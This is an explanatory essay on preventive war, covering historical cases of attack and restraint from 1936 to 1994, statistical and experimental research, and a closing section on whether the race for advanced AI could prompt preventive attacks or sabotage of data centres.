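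The French foreign minister, Pierre-Étienne Flandin, called for "urgent, brutal, decisive measures", according to New America's *Remembering the Rhineland* (2016). He took his case to London, along with supportive replies from Czechoslovakia, Romania, Yugoslavia and other states. According to Langworth's *Churchill and the Rhineland*, Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin answered that the British people wanted peace. Flandin then suggested just inviting Hitler to withdraw during negotiations that would probably give him the Rhineland back anyway. Baldwin thought even this too risky, and said Britain was in no state to go to war.

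France had no workable plan to act alone. Its generals had prepared for full mobilisation rather than a quick, limited advance, and they greatly overestimated the German force by counting police and paramilitaries as soldiers. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, was relieved that France was "not in the mood for a military adventure". In a memorandum of 8 March, reprinted in *The Organisation of Collective Self-Defence*, he advised discouraging any French attack, because France could use the Locarno treaty to demand British help.

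Scholars disagree about why Britain refused. The political scientist Scott Silverstone argues that British leaders doubted that a military victory would make them safer. According to The American Conservative's *The Temptation for Preventative War Just Won't Go Away*, a review of his 2018 book, they feared that a defeated Germany would want revenge and be even more determined to overturn Versailles. They also worried that the public would not unite behind such a war, and that the peace after it would look illegitimate. Levy thinks this argument is important but needs more testing.

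Ripsman and Levy (2008) offer a different explanation in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*. They find that British leaders believed the balance had already tipped towards Germany by 1936, but expected rearmament to tip it back by the end of the decade. If so, Britain had no preventive motive and had a reason to wait, as King Archidamus thought Sparta did in 432 BCE.

Eden's memorandum gives some support to both views. He wanted "as far-reaching and enduring a settlement as possible" with Hitler, which suggests he was doing more than playing for time. But he expected Hitler to break any treaty once Germany was strong enough. Neville Chamberlain, who succeeded Baldwin in 1937, was more hopeful and believed German demands were limited, according to RealClearHistory's *Reflecting on the Rhineland Crisis* (2026).

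### The Soviet Union, 1945–54

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), Marc Trachtenberg shows that many Americans expected to lose this advantage and that they discussed preventive war much more widely than people later remembered.

After the Soviet test, a team led by Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, wrote NSC-68, a secret review of American strategy completed in April 1950. The team predicted that within four years the Soviet Union would have enough bombs and aircraft to threaten America's survival, and might then "strike swiftly and with stealth". Nitze already thought war considerably more likely than it had been the previous autumn, according to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography.

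In August 1950, Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, told a crowd in Boston that the United States would suffer if it sat idly by and proposed that Americans become "aggressors for peace". The State Department disowned the speech. A week later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. Most advocates of preventive war were more careful, and the military historian Gentile notes that they were often cryptic because striking first went against a powerful American ideal.

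While only the United States had atomic bombs, attacking the Soviet Union would probably not have won a war. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948. A study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, concluded in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, according to the historian Holloway. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun western Europe. Nitze's team rejected a preventive war partly for these military reasons and partly because a surprise attack would be "repugnant to many Americans".

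The military argument against an attack was weaker by 1953, when the United States had about a thousand nuclear bombs and the Soviet Union had relatively few. That September, President Dwight Eisenhower wrote privately that the cost of an endless arms race might force the country to consider whether to "initiate war at the most propitious moment". The following May, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet Union had many hydrogen bombs. General Matthew Ridgway, the army chief of staff, objected that this violated the nation's founding principles.

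Eisenhower rejected preventive war against the Soviet Union. In June 1954 he asked senior officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok without a government. Two months later he told reporters that preventive war was "an impossibility today" because it would leave cities in ruins and many thousands dead. By the end of the year, his official strategy explicitly ruled it out.

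### China's bomb, 1963–64

President John F. Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be the worst event of the 1960s, one of his advisers recalled. State Department officials worried less about the weapon itself than about China's neighbours loosening their ties with Washington once China looked stronger. The CIA feared that other countries would want bombs too.

*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show that the discussions of an attack went well beyond talk, and that McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, was one of the officials most interested in force. Bundy later dismissed the discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent".

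In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed ways to make China accept a nuclear test ban, from propaganda to a single nuclear strike. They advised against open force, partly because China might sign a ban under pressure and then break it. They warned that if the United States acted alone, China might retaliate and the war might spread, but Soviet support would improve the odds.

Kennedy therefore tried to bring in Moscow. In July he told Averell Harriman, his negotiator for the test ban, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. He had even considered giving up a planned NATO nuclear force that the Soviets disliked. Khrushchev was not interested, and predicted that having the bomb would make China "more restrained", because countries without one shouted the loudest. He was also quarrelling bitterly with Beijing,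 and other communists would have been outraged if they learned he was plotting with Washington.

In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, proposed a commando raid instead. Kennedy doubted that aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men so far inland without being shot down, and did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 landing in Cuba. The Joint Chiefs completed a plan for conventional bombing in December, after Kennedy's assassination. The plan required so many sorties that they suggested studying a nuclear attack as well.

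Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the most thorough case for restraint. He argued in 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could strike China and China could not strike back at American territory. He expected China to remain cautious and use its weapons mainly to deter an attack. In April 1964 he estimated that bombing China's nuclear facilities would delay its program by perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground. American intelligence might have missed some targets, and China could retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. An attack would have removed India's most immediate reason to build a bomb, but he did not think this justified the risk.

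On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' recommendation to let China test rather than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", while leaving open an attack if war broke out for other reasons. He also approved another approach to Moscow. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Bundy ten days later that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against either superpower. Johnson was also running for election as the candidate of peace, which gave him a further reason for caution. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

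### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

Five years later, in August 1969, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union bombed China's nuclear sites. By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb and was developing missiles, and Soviet and Chinese troops had fought over an island in the Ussuri River that March.

Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, gave a second-hand account that Defence Minister Andrei Grechko wanted a massive nuclear strike. Burr and Richelson leave open whether the Soviets ever intended to attack. They also cite a journalist's claim that President Richard Nixon seriously considered tacitly supporting an attack. In September, a senior American official publicly warned that an escalation of the conflict would deeply concern the United States.

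Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin met his Chinese counterpart, Zhou Enlai, at Beijing airport that month, and border talks began in October. If the threats were meant to make China negotiate, they succeeded. We do not know what stopped any Soviet leaders who did want to attack, but a war with China would have been enormous, and it was uncertain how the United States would react.

### North Korea, 1994

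North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded fuel containing enough plutonium for several bombs from its reactor at Yongbyon, and it was building two much larger reactors. Secretary of Defense William Perry warned that within two or three years the North could be making a dozen bombs a year.

New America reports that Perry urged President Bill Clinton to bomb Yongbyon, but Perry later said that he had kept the strike in reserve and recommended sanctions and reinforcements first. Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, publicly called for an attack unless North Korea let inspectors ensure that it was not extracting the plutonium.

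The Pentagon had a plan to destroy the reactor with precision-guided weapons. Perry and Ashton Carter, then one of his assistant secretaries, wrote in 2002 that they had been highly confident it would work without spreading radioactive material. They were much less confident about what would follow. Seoul lay within range of North Korean artillery.

In May, according to Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas*, military leaders told Clinton they expected a full war to cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first 90 days, not counting civilians. General Gary Luck, the American commander in Korea, thought that a million people might die. These estimates were for a full war, and nobody could say how likely the strike was to start one.

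On 16 June, while Clinton and his advisers were discussing reinforcements, former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to say that Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, had offered to freeze the nuclear programme. In October the two governments agreed that North Korea would stop its work at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and two reactors less suited to making weapons.

### Why leaders held back

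The table gives a rough judgement of how much each reason mattered. It leaves out 1969 because the evidence for Soviet motives is too thin.

| Reason for restraint | Germany, 1936 | Soviet Union, 1945–54 | China, 1963–64 | North Korea, 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt that an attack would solve the problem | Major | Major, especially before 1950 | Major | Minor |
| Retaliation against allies | Minor | Major | Moderate | Major |
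| Moral or political objections | Major | Major | Major | Minor |
| Belief that deterrence would work | Minor | Moderate | Major | Minor |
| A diplomatic alternative | Major | Minor | Minor | Major |

American leaders had more reason to doubt the target than they knew in 1964. Their analysts had assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and thought they had found the necessary reactor at Baotou, but there was no reactor there. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which the analysts believed was behind schedule but which had begun producing suitable material in January. Robert Johnson had thought a sabotage team might be able to destroy Baotou, but even a completely successful raid could have left the Lanzhou plant running.

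In 1994 American planners were much more confident about their target, but the United States still did not attack. North Korea could deter an attack without a nuclear weapon because it could already do terrible damage to Seoul. China had fewer ways of hurting the United States or its allies in 1964, so the case against attacking it depended more on the belief that a nuclear-armed China would behave cautiously.

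How much leaders cared about the morality of striking first is harder to tell, because a moral objection is also a respectable excuse for avoiding a dangerous war. But Nitze's team and General Ridgway raised moral objections in secret papers, where they had less need to impress the public. American leaders also had strong military reasons for restraint in 1950, so Eisenhower's refusal in 1954, when he had a large nuclear advantage, is a better test of whether morality mattered. Even then he had some military reasons for restraint, since a few Soviet bombers might have reached American cities and the Soviet army could have attacked western Europe.

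American leaders seem to have objected less to a first strike if they could disguise it or blame it on the other side. Kennedy mused about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy China's nuclear facilities, and President Johnson ruled out only an "unprovoked" attack. The strategist Bernard Brodie, whom Levy quotes, thought that Americans would support bold action only out of great anger or great fright, and that a sudden rise in a rival's strength would not produce enough of either. The attacks of 11 September 2001 produced both, which helps to explain why Americans accepted a preventive argument for invading Iraq.

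### Did restraint look right afterwards?

The decision not to attack the Soviet Union looks right. The Cold War ended without a nuclear war, while a preventive war would certainly have killed millions of people. But the two sides came close to nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, so the good outcome was partly due to luck.

Forecasts that China would be cautious also proved more accurate than Kennedy's fears. China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, did not begin using them as cover to attack its neighbours, and hosted President Nixon in 1972. Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would undoubtedly have done far more harm than good. Kennedy's advisers were partly right about proliferation, since India tested a nuclear device in 1974.

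Winston Churchill later called the Second World War "The Unnecessary War" and said that none had ever been easier to stop. People who favour preventive attacks have cited 1936 ever since. Henderson notes in *Hitler and the Rhineland, 1936* that Eden himself had the Rhineland in mind when Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal in 1956. The war he then joined as prime minister was a failure.

New America defends the leaders of 1936 by arguing that nobody could see the future clearly. It also finds that no prominent British politician, not even Churchill, called for joining France in a preventive war. But ignorance is only a partial excuse. Eden could not foresee how much Hitler would destroy, but his memorandum shows that he already expected Hitler to break his agreements once he was strong enough.

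In hindsight, even a modest chance of stopping Hitler in 1936 looks worth a great deal. France probably could have driven out the small German force in the Rhineland, but it is much less certain whether Hitler would then have fallen or would have rearmed and tried again. Waiting gave Britain time to build the fighters and radar that helped it survive in 1940, but Germany also used those years to arm, and it conquered France in six weeks.

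North Korea is the other case that critics of restraint cite. The 1994 agreement kept Yongbyon frozen for eight years, but it collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 and now has dozens, along with missiles that can probably reach the United States. In 2006, Perry and Carter themselves called for a strike on a North Korean missile at its launch site. Clinton avoided a war that might have killed hundreds of thousands of people, and North Korea has not used its weapons, but if it ever does, many people will conclude that he should have attacked.

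## When does fear of a rising rival lead to war?

In a 2011 review of research on preventive war, Levy could think of no war that the preventive motive had caused by itself. Yet other scholars have called preventive wars common. The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, and Paul Schroeder called preventive war a normal tool of statecraft.

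Both views can be right, because they answer different questions. Taylor asked why states had started the wars that happened, while Levy asked whether fear of decline ever leads to war on its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments fear a rival's growth on 100 occasions and go to war on 8 of them, and that two other wars start for unrelated reasons. Fear was then present in 80 per cent of the wars, even though it led to war only 8 per cent of the time. Schroeder also counts more preventive wars than Levy because he defines them more broadly.

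Neither percentage shows that fear makes war more likely. To learn that, we would also need to know how often states fight when nobody expects to decline. If the two unrelated wars came out of only 25 such occasions, the risk there would also be 8 per cent, and fear would have made no difference.

### What the comparative studies found

In the best-known count, Graham Allison lists sixteen cases since 1500 in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, twelve of which ended in war. He says he tried to include every case, but historians have no agreed list of ruling and rising powers to check his against. One of his four peaceful cases is Germany's growing influence in Europe since 1990, though nobody expected Britain or France to go to war with Germany over it.

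Allison's coding also often misidentifies which state feared the other's rise. He lists Japan in 1941 as a rising power challenging the United States, but Japan attacked because it expected to fall behind. He also lists Germany in 1914 as a rising power challenging Britain, though German generals worried most about Russia's rise. His count of twelve wars in sixteen cases is therefore a poor estimate of how likely a declining state is to attack.

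Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, made the first general statistical test of the preventive motive. He found that it was often present when states went to war but had no consistent effect on the probability of war. Leaders act on the power they expect a rival to have, so Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, built a statistical model to forecast that power. Unlike Lemke, they found that when a state's forecast chance of winning a future war rose, its rival became more likely to start a war against it.

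In *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, Lee (2006) studied twelve power shifts between great powers from 1860 to 1945. He chose cases in which the two states' relative economic output had changed by at least 20 per cent over about a decade and the declining state's planners saw the other state as their main enemy. He argues that the result of a power shift depends on the declining state's military strategy. An attrition strategy wears the enemy down in frontal battles. A manoeuvre strategy goes around or through the enemy's weak points to paralyse its army, as Germany did in France in 1940.

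A manoeuvre strategy makes war more tempting because it offers the prospect of a quick victory with few losses. It also gives the declining state more to lose by waiting, since a rival that gains more troops can use them to fill the gaps on which the plan depends. And because the plan relies on surprise, the rival is likely to underestimate the declining state and offer it too little in negotiations.

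All five declining states with manoeuvre strategies started wars: France in 1870, Japan in 1904, Germany in 1914 and 1941, and Japan in 1941. Of the seven with attrition strategies, two avoided war, and in four of the other five cases the rising state attacked.

Lee compared his theory with three others. The first is Dale Copeland's, which he applies to 1914 and 1941. When there are several great powers, Copeland expects a declining state to start a major war only if it has marked military superiority. Without that superiority, it would face a long war that weakened it relative to the states that stayed out. When there are only two great powers, no other great power can gain by staying out, so a declining state may attack even a rival of equal strength. According to offence-defence theory, preventive wars are likely when attacking is easier than defending. In power transition theory, the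 rising state attacks once it has caught up, although Lee objects that such a state would gain by waiting.

Lee counted a theory as right only if it predicted both whether war broke out and who started it. In the last column below, calculated from his data, a theory only has to predict correctly whether the declining state would attack.

| Theory | Right about war and attacker (of 12) | Right about whether the declining state attacked (of 12) |
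|---|---|---|
| Lee: military strategy | 7 | 11 |
| Copeland: military superiority | 4 | 8 |
| Offence-defence balance | 3 | 7 |
| Power transition | 2 | 6 |

On the narrower question, Lee's theory fails only for Austria-Hungary, which attacked in 1914 with an attrition strategy. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because eight of his ten cases of war belong to the two world wars and so are not independent. The desire for war may also produce the plan, since leaders who want a war have reason to devise a plan that promises a quick victory. Lee replies that states always want such plans but often cannot produce them, because they lack good intelligence or able strategists. But Japan's army and navy agreed on a joint strategy for war with the United States only after the asset freeze of 1941, so in that case the fear came before the plan.

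*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010) examines the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. It found that states were more likely to attack when they thought the target might use nuclear weapons or become aggressive in other ways. A history of violent conflict between the two states was also a strong predictor. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor but left Algeria's nuclear plants alone, which Fuhrmann attributes partly to Israel and Algeria never having fought a major war.

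Fuhrmann and Kreps also concluded that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation does not deter such attacks. That is hard to reconcile with the American decision on North Korea in 1994, or with India's decisions about Pakistan in the 1980s. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a plan to bomb Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called off the raid at the last minute. Fuhrmann reports that India held back partly for fear that "the international community would condemn us". The discrepancy may arise because the study groups attacks together with plans that were never carried out. A government can feel threatened enough to plan a raid and then drop it because of the likely consequences. The study is therefore better evidence of what makes leaders consider an attack than of what makes them launch one.

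In *Logics of War* (2013), the political scientist Alex Weisiger finds that wars driven by fear of decline tend to be longer and deadlier than others. When two states fight because they disagree about their relative strength, they learn from the fighting which of them was right and can settle. But fighting does not make a rising state's promises any more reliable, so a declining state may hold out for a victory that cripples its rival permanently. The Peloponnesian War and the First World War fit this pattern well. Japan's war with Russia in 1904–05 does not, because Japan accepted a limited settlement after nineteen months, when it was running short of men and money.

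### Experiments on shifting power

Experiments can control how much weight people give to the future, which historians can seldom measure in leaders. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) had people bargain repeatedly over a prize, playing for real money. One player proposed a division, and the other could accept or reject it. Rejection cost both players something and sent the whole prize to a lottery. The proposer's chances of winning that lottery would improve in later rounds. Tingley varied the probability that the game would continue, and bargaining broke down more often when that probability was higher, especially once the players had some experience.

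In many other games, people cooperate more when they expect to meet again. But in this game, more rounds meant more times the weakening player would have to accept a worse deal. The two-period model described earlier works the same way. In its first example, the declining state preferred war, worth 1.5, to peace, worth 1.4. If the second period had only a 50% chance of happening, war would be worth 1.1 and peace 1.2, so the state would not fight.

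Kai Quek and others have run similar bargaining experiments. Tingley's *Rising Power on the Mind* summarizes the earlier laboratory work as showing that people are more likely to reject offers from someone whose power will grow, but not when the shift is small. *Emotions and the Micro-Foundations of Commitment Problems* (Renshon, Lee and Tingley 2017) also measured players' emotional arousal by skin conductance. Aroused players were worse at thinking ahead, and so less likely to reject offers for fear of the future. In these games, at least, fear of a rising rival was closer to calculation than to panic.

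Tingley then asked 1,372 Americans about an imaginary island that the United States shared with another country. The other country wanted a small part of the American territory, and respondents could accept the demand or reject it and risk a conflict. They were most likely to reject it if the other country was going to become much more powerful. But this effect disappeared when Tingley told them that both countries would publicly agree to the new division. In theory, the agreement should not have mattered, because nothing would force the stronger country to keep it.

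A second group of 1,388 Americans imagined that the United States had recently become the stronger side. Larger gains in power made them more willing to demand land, but most did not want any, even though they had read that many Americans were unhappy with the existing border. In a separate test that left out this detail, support for taking more land disappeared. Rising states may therefore be less greedy than they are in the standard models, although a declining state cannot count on that.

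Such experiments are good evidence that a large expected shift in power can make people more aggressive even without an old grievance, but poor evidence of how strong the effect is among leaders deciding whether to go to war. The players risked small sums of money, and the survey respondents risked nothing by answering questions about an imaginary island, whereas leaders know their decision may kill thousands of people. Leaders also have more experience of broken agreements than the respondents do.

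### Why the studies disagree

Lemke's result differs from Bell and Johnson's partly because power is hard to measure. Most statistical work uses national figures on armies, industry and population. These record gradual growth well, but Levy points out that they miss sudden changes. They do not capture the completion of the Trans-Siberian Railway, Russia's army and railway reforms, Egypt's arms deal of 1955 or Iraq's nuclear programme. Some of the years in which leaders were most afraid would therefore look uneventful in such data.

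A single index also doesn't show which kind of power leaders feared. Levy notes that in the mid-1930s France worried most about the German army, while Britain worried about the German air force. He recommends using several separate measures and adds that arms sales, at least, are easy to count.

Bell and Johnson's forecast of future power comes closer to what the theory requires, but it is a researcher's forecast, which can differ from what leaders fear. Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme in 2003, so even a perfectly accurate measure of its prospects would not have captured the fear that led the United States to attack.

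Another problem with measures based on economic growth is that economic shifts large and fast enough to cause a preventive war are exceedingly rare (Monteiro and Debs 2018, *An Economic Theory of War*). A study of economic shifts will therefore contain few examples of the situation that is most dangerous according to the theory. All but one of Lee's economic shifts lasted ten years or more, but the deadlines that worried leaders in 1914 and 1941 came from railways and oil.

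Researchers also count different outcomes. Many count only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, which leaves out the raids on the Iraqi and Syrian reactors. Their data include thousands of peaceful years but do not record whether anyone proposed an attack during them. Fuhrmann and Kreps tried to list such proposals for nuclear programmes, where officials often wrote their plans down. Nobody has made a comparable list for most other power shifts.

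### What makes the motive stronger or weaker

The motive for preventive war grows stronger with the size and speed of the expected shift in power. Levy suggests that leaders treat a fast shift as a sign of how far their rival will eventually get ahead. A shift they expect to last is more dangerous than one they expect to reverse. Britain's leaders expected a reversal in the 1930s.

Leaders also consider how the rival will use its power. Both the nuclear data and the historical cases suggest that an old rivalry or a territorial dispute makes them expect the rival to use it against them. Britain came to fear the German fleet more than the American one mainly because Germany was closer and harder to satisfy.

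Other states can make a preventive attack more or less likely. Allies may make it feasible, as France and Britain did for Israel in 1956, or a patron may forbid it, as the United States did in 2008 when Israel wanted to bomb Iran. Levy agrees with Copeland that power shifts are more dangerous when there are only two great powers, because the declining one cannot find a strong ally and need not fear that a third power will profit from its losses. But there have been few such periods. Copeland relies on Sparta and Athens, Carthage and Rome, France and the Habsburgs, and the Cold War. The last did not lead to a major war, and nuclear weapons may explain that better than the number of great powers does.

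The type of government probably matters too, though less than some scholars once thought. In *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, Schweller (1992) found that no democracy had ever started a preventive war. Declining democracies accommodated rising democracies, and formed alliances or built up their own forces against rising dictatorships. He limited the claim to strong opponents because he thought voters might tolerate an attack on a weak one. That exception covers the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the Israeli attacks of 1981 and 2007 were too small to count as wars. Israel's 1956 campaign against Egypt is harder to reconcile with his claim because Egypt was a much larger country, although Israel fought alongside two great powers.

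Levy considers it too strong to say that democracies never start preventive wars, but thinks they may well be less likely to do so than other states. Two possible reasons are moral objections and the short time horizons of elected leaders. If Tingley's experiment is a guide, short time horizons would prevent war during a power shift even if voters had no moral objection to attacking first.

Voters do not reliably object, either. In a November 2003 survey described in the Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War*, 47 per cent of Americans supported using force against Iran if it was suspected of developing nuclear weapons, and 43 per cent opposed it. Party and ideology predicted their answers best. A president whose own supporters favour an attack may therefore feel little pressure from voters to hold back.

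### The cases compared

The table compares the main cases on three of these conditions. Its entries are rough judgements of what leaders believed at the time, not of what later proved true. It leaves out the war with Iran that began in 2026 because the American motive is still unclear.

| Declining state and rival | Sudden shift expected? | Prospects of an attack | Alternative that leaders trusted? | Decision |
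|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparta and Athens, 432 BCE | In part | Good | No | War |
| Japan and Russia, 1904 | Yes | Even | No | War |
| Germany and Russia, 1914 | Yes | Fair, if Britain stayed out | No | War |
| Japan and the United States, 1941 | Yes | Poor | No | War |
| Israel and Egypt, October 1956 | Yes | Good, with allies | In part | War |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Yes | Good | No | Strike |
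| United States and Iraq, 2003 | Yes | Good | No | War |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | Yes | Good | No | Strike |
| Israel and Iran, 2025 | In part | Good | No | War |
| Britain and the United States, 1895–1906 | No | Poor | Yes | No attack |
| Britain and Germany, 1936 | In part | Doubtful | Yes | No attack |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–54 | Yes | Doubtful, then ruinous even in victory | In part | No attack |
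| Israel and Egypt, winter 1955–56 | Yes | Doubtful | In part | No attack |
| United States and China, 1963–64 | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | No attack |
| United States and North Korea, 1994 | Yes | Very costly | Yes | No attack |
| Israel and Iran, 2010–12 | Yes | Doubtful | In part | No attack |

Leaders expected a sudden shift in most of the attacks and most of the cases of restraint, so that expectation seems to make them consider attacking without determining whether they do. Their view of an attack's prospects distinguishes the two groups much better. They thought the prospects were good in six of the nine attacks and in none of the seven cases of restraint.

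The column on alternatives separates the groups even more clearly, but it is less reliable evidence of what causes war, because leaders who have decided to fight tend to conclude that nothing else will work. Sparta could have accepted arbitration in 432 BCE, and UN inspectors were at work in Iraq in March 2003. In both cases the attacker may have dismissed the available alternative because it already wanted war.

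Israel's decisions on Egypt and Iran offer a cleaner comparison, because in each case the same state faced the same rival twice. Israel's fear changed less than its opportunities did. It attacked Egypt once it had allies, and Iran once Hezbollah and Iran's air defences were much weaker.

Japan broke this pattern twice, attacking Russia with about an even chance of winning and the United States with a much lower one. In both cases its leaders thought that waiting would be disastrous, and the other side offered them less than they considered tolerable. If a rising state leaves its rival no acceptable alternative to war, the rival may therefore attack even when its odds of winning are poor.

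Germany in 1905 is a different kind of exception. It had better odds than in 1914 but feared Russia less, and it did not start a war. In most of the later cases, fear without a good opportunity did not lead to war either.

These comparisons cannot give a probability of war, because the list contains well-known cases and the records of failed proposals are incomplete. Anyone filling in the table also knows how each case ended, and may therefore rate an attacker's prospects as better than they seemed beforehand.

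### What rising states do about the danger

A rising state should want to avoid war until it is stronger, but it can only try to do so if it sees the danger. Russian leaders in 1904 and many American officials in 1941 did not see it. Russia in 1914 also had reason to wait, but Levy and Mulligan argue that it feared losing too much if it backed down again.

Germany before the First World War was a rising power that did fear a preventive attack. Its naval leaders worried that the Royal Navy would destroy their fleet before it was complete, much as it had seized Denmark's at Copenhagen in 1807. Their fear had some basis, since Admiral Fisher, by his own account, suggested such an attack to King Edward VII, who told him he must be mad. Germany kept building anyway because its naval leaders believed a large enough fleet would deter Britain from fighting. But Britain built faster and drew closer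 to France and Russia.

A state that cannot yet defend what it is building usually hides it, as Iraq did after 1981 and Syria did from the start. Secrecy can protect a programme, but if the programme is discovered, having hidden it makes the state look more dangerous. A state with a record of hiding things also has trouble proving its innocence, even when it is telling the truth, as Iraq found in 2003.

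Reassurance has the opposite drawback, because inspections that can show a rival it has nothing to fear also show it what to bomb. A rising state is more likely to accept that risk if it trusts the other side to keep the agreement, and the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear agreement gave Iran good reason for distrust. Restraint can also reassure. The United States left much of its naval potential unused around 1900, although it did not do so to calm Britain.

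A rising state can also deter an attack with weapons it already has. North Korea's artillery protected its reactor in 1994, and for years Hezbollah's rockets helped to protect Iran. Deterrence works only while those weapons survive, and losing them can prompt the attack they were meant to prevent. Arming faster is riskier, because it hastens the shift in power that the rival fears and may give the rival a deadline for attacking.

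India and Pakistan partly solved this problem. During the 1984 crisis, Fuhrmann writes, Pakistani officials considered attacking Indian nuclear installations in turn, so each side had something to lose. In December 1988 the two governments signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of these sites every January. The agreement did not stop either country from building a bomb, and no outside power enforces it. But each side can retaliate if the other breaks it, which makes the promise easier to believe than one that only a rising state has to keep.

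## What do the cases suggest about conflict over advanced AI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most important tasks. Some researchers think the first state to have it could speed up its economy and weapons research so much that no other state would catch up. A government that believes this about a rival has a preventive motive, and the rival's promises may do little to remove it.

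Most of the debate concerns the United States, which leads in AI, and China. As far as the public record shows, no state has yet attacked another to slow the other's AI development. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it was retaliating in a war that began for other reasons. The evidence therefore consists of theory, exercises and comparisons with older cases.

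### How likely is a preventive attack?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) used three scenarios to examine how the pressure to attack might lead to war. They judged that war was unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state was more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, also uses three scenarios and reaches the same conclusions, but it compares the likelihood of preventive attacks rather than preventive wars. The broader term fits the historical record better, since Israel's raids of 1981 and 2007 did not start wars.

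Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, quotes the four variables in the final version: the expected shift in power, how well different kinds of attack would work, the costs of those attacks, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last.

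Nuclear history partly supports the finding about monopolies. Israel, widely believed to be the only nuclear-armed state in the Middle East, has attacked nuclear programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. A state that already has a powerful technology knows what the technology can do, and may be strong enough to attack at little risk. But the United States did not use its atomic monopoly to attack the Soviet Union before 1949, and it let China test a bomb in 1964. A monopoly can therefore give a state both a motive and the means to attack without making an attack likely.

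### Would threats of sabotage keep the peace?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect the fear of attack to restrain the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a state that built it could dominate every other state, or lose control of it and endanger everyone, so rivals would disable the project before it was finished. Rivals would start with espionage and covert sabotage, and might go as far as physical attacks on data centres. A state that expects this response has little reason to try for dominance.

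Hendrycks and his co-authors call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They believe it already exists, because sabotage is fairly easy and defence is hard. Putting a large data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They want governments to keep sabotage from escalating into war by making clear in advance how they would respond to a dangerous project, building data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections.

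The history they cite supports only part of this argument. They mention that American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the 1960s, but those officials decided against it. They also compare AI sabotage to Stuxnet, which delayed Iran's enrichment work but did not stop it. Fear of attack did not stop other programmes. Iraq and Syria pursued theirs in secret, and Germany kept enlarging its fleet before 1914 although its naval leaders feared a British attack. Fear may have kept some governments from ever starting, but such decisions leave few records.

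Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr criticised the proposal soon after it appeared, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Mazarr summarises their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would seldom be good enough to justify a war, and there would be no obvious threshold for attacking. Each side would be almost paranoid about the other, which could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

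The objection about targets is weaker against covert sabotage, which does not require hundreds of missiles. Mazarr's comparison with the Cold War is a stronger objection to MAIM. Nuclear deterrence rested on each side's ability to retaliate after being attacked, so neither gained by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants the United States to improve its intelligence, keep investing in AI, and make its AI industry and wider society harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise puts resilience ahead of winning the race, and adds that the United States should prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons.

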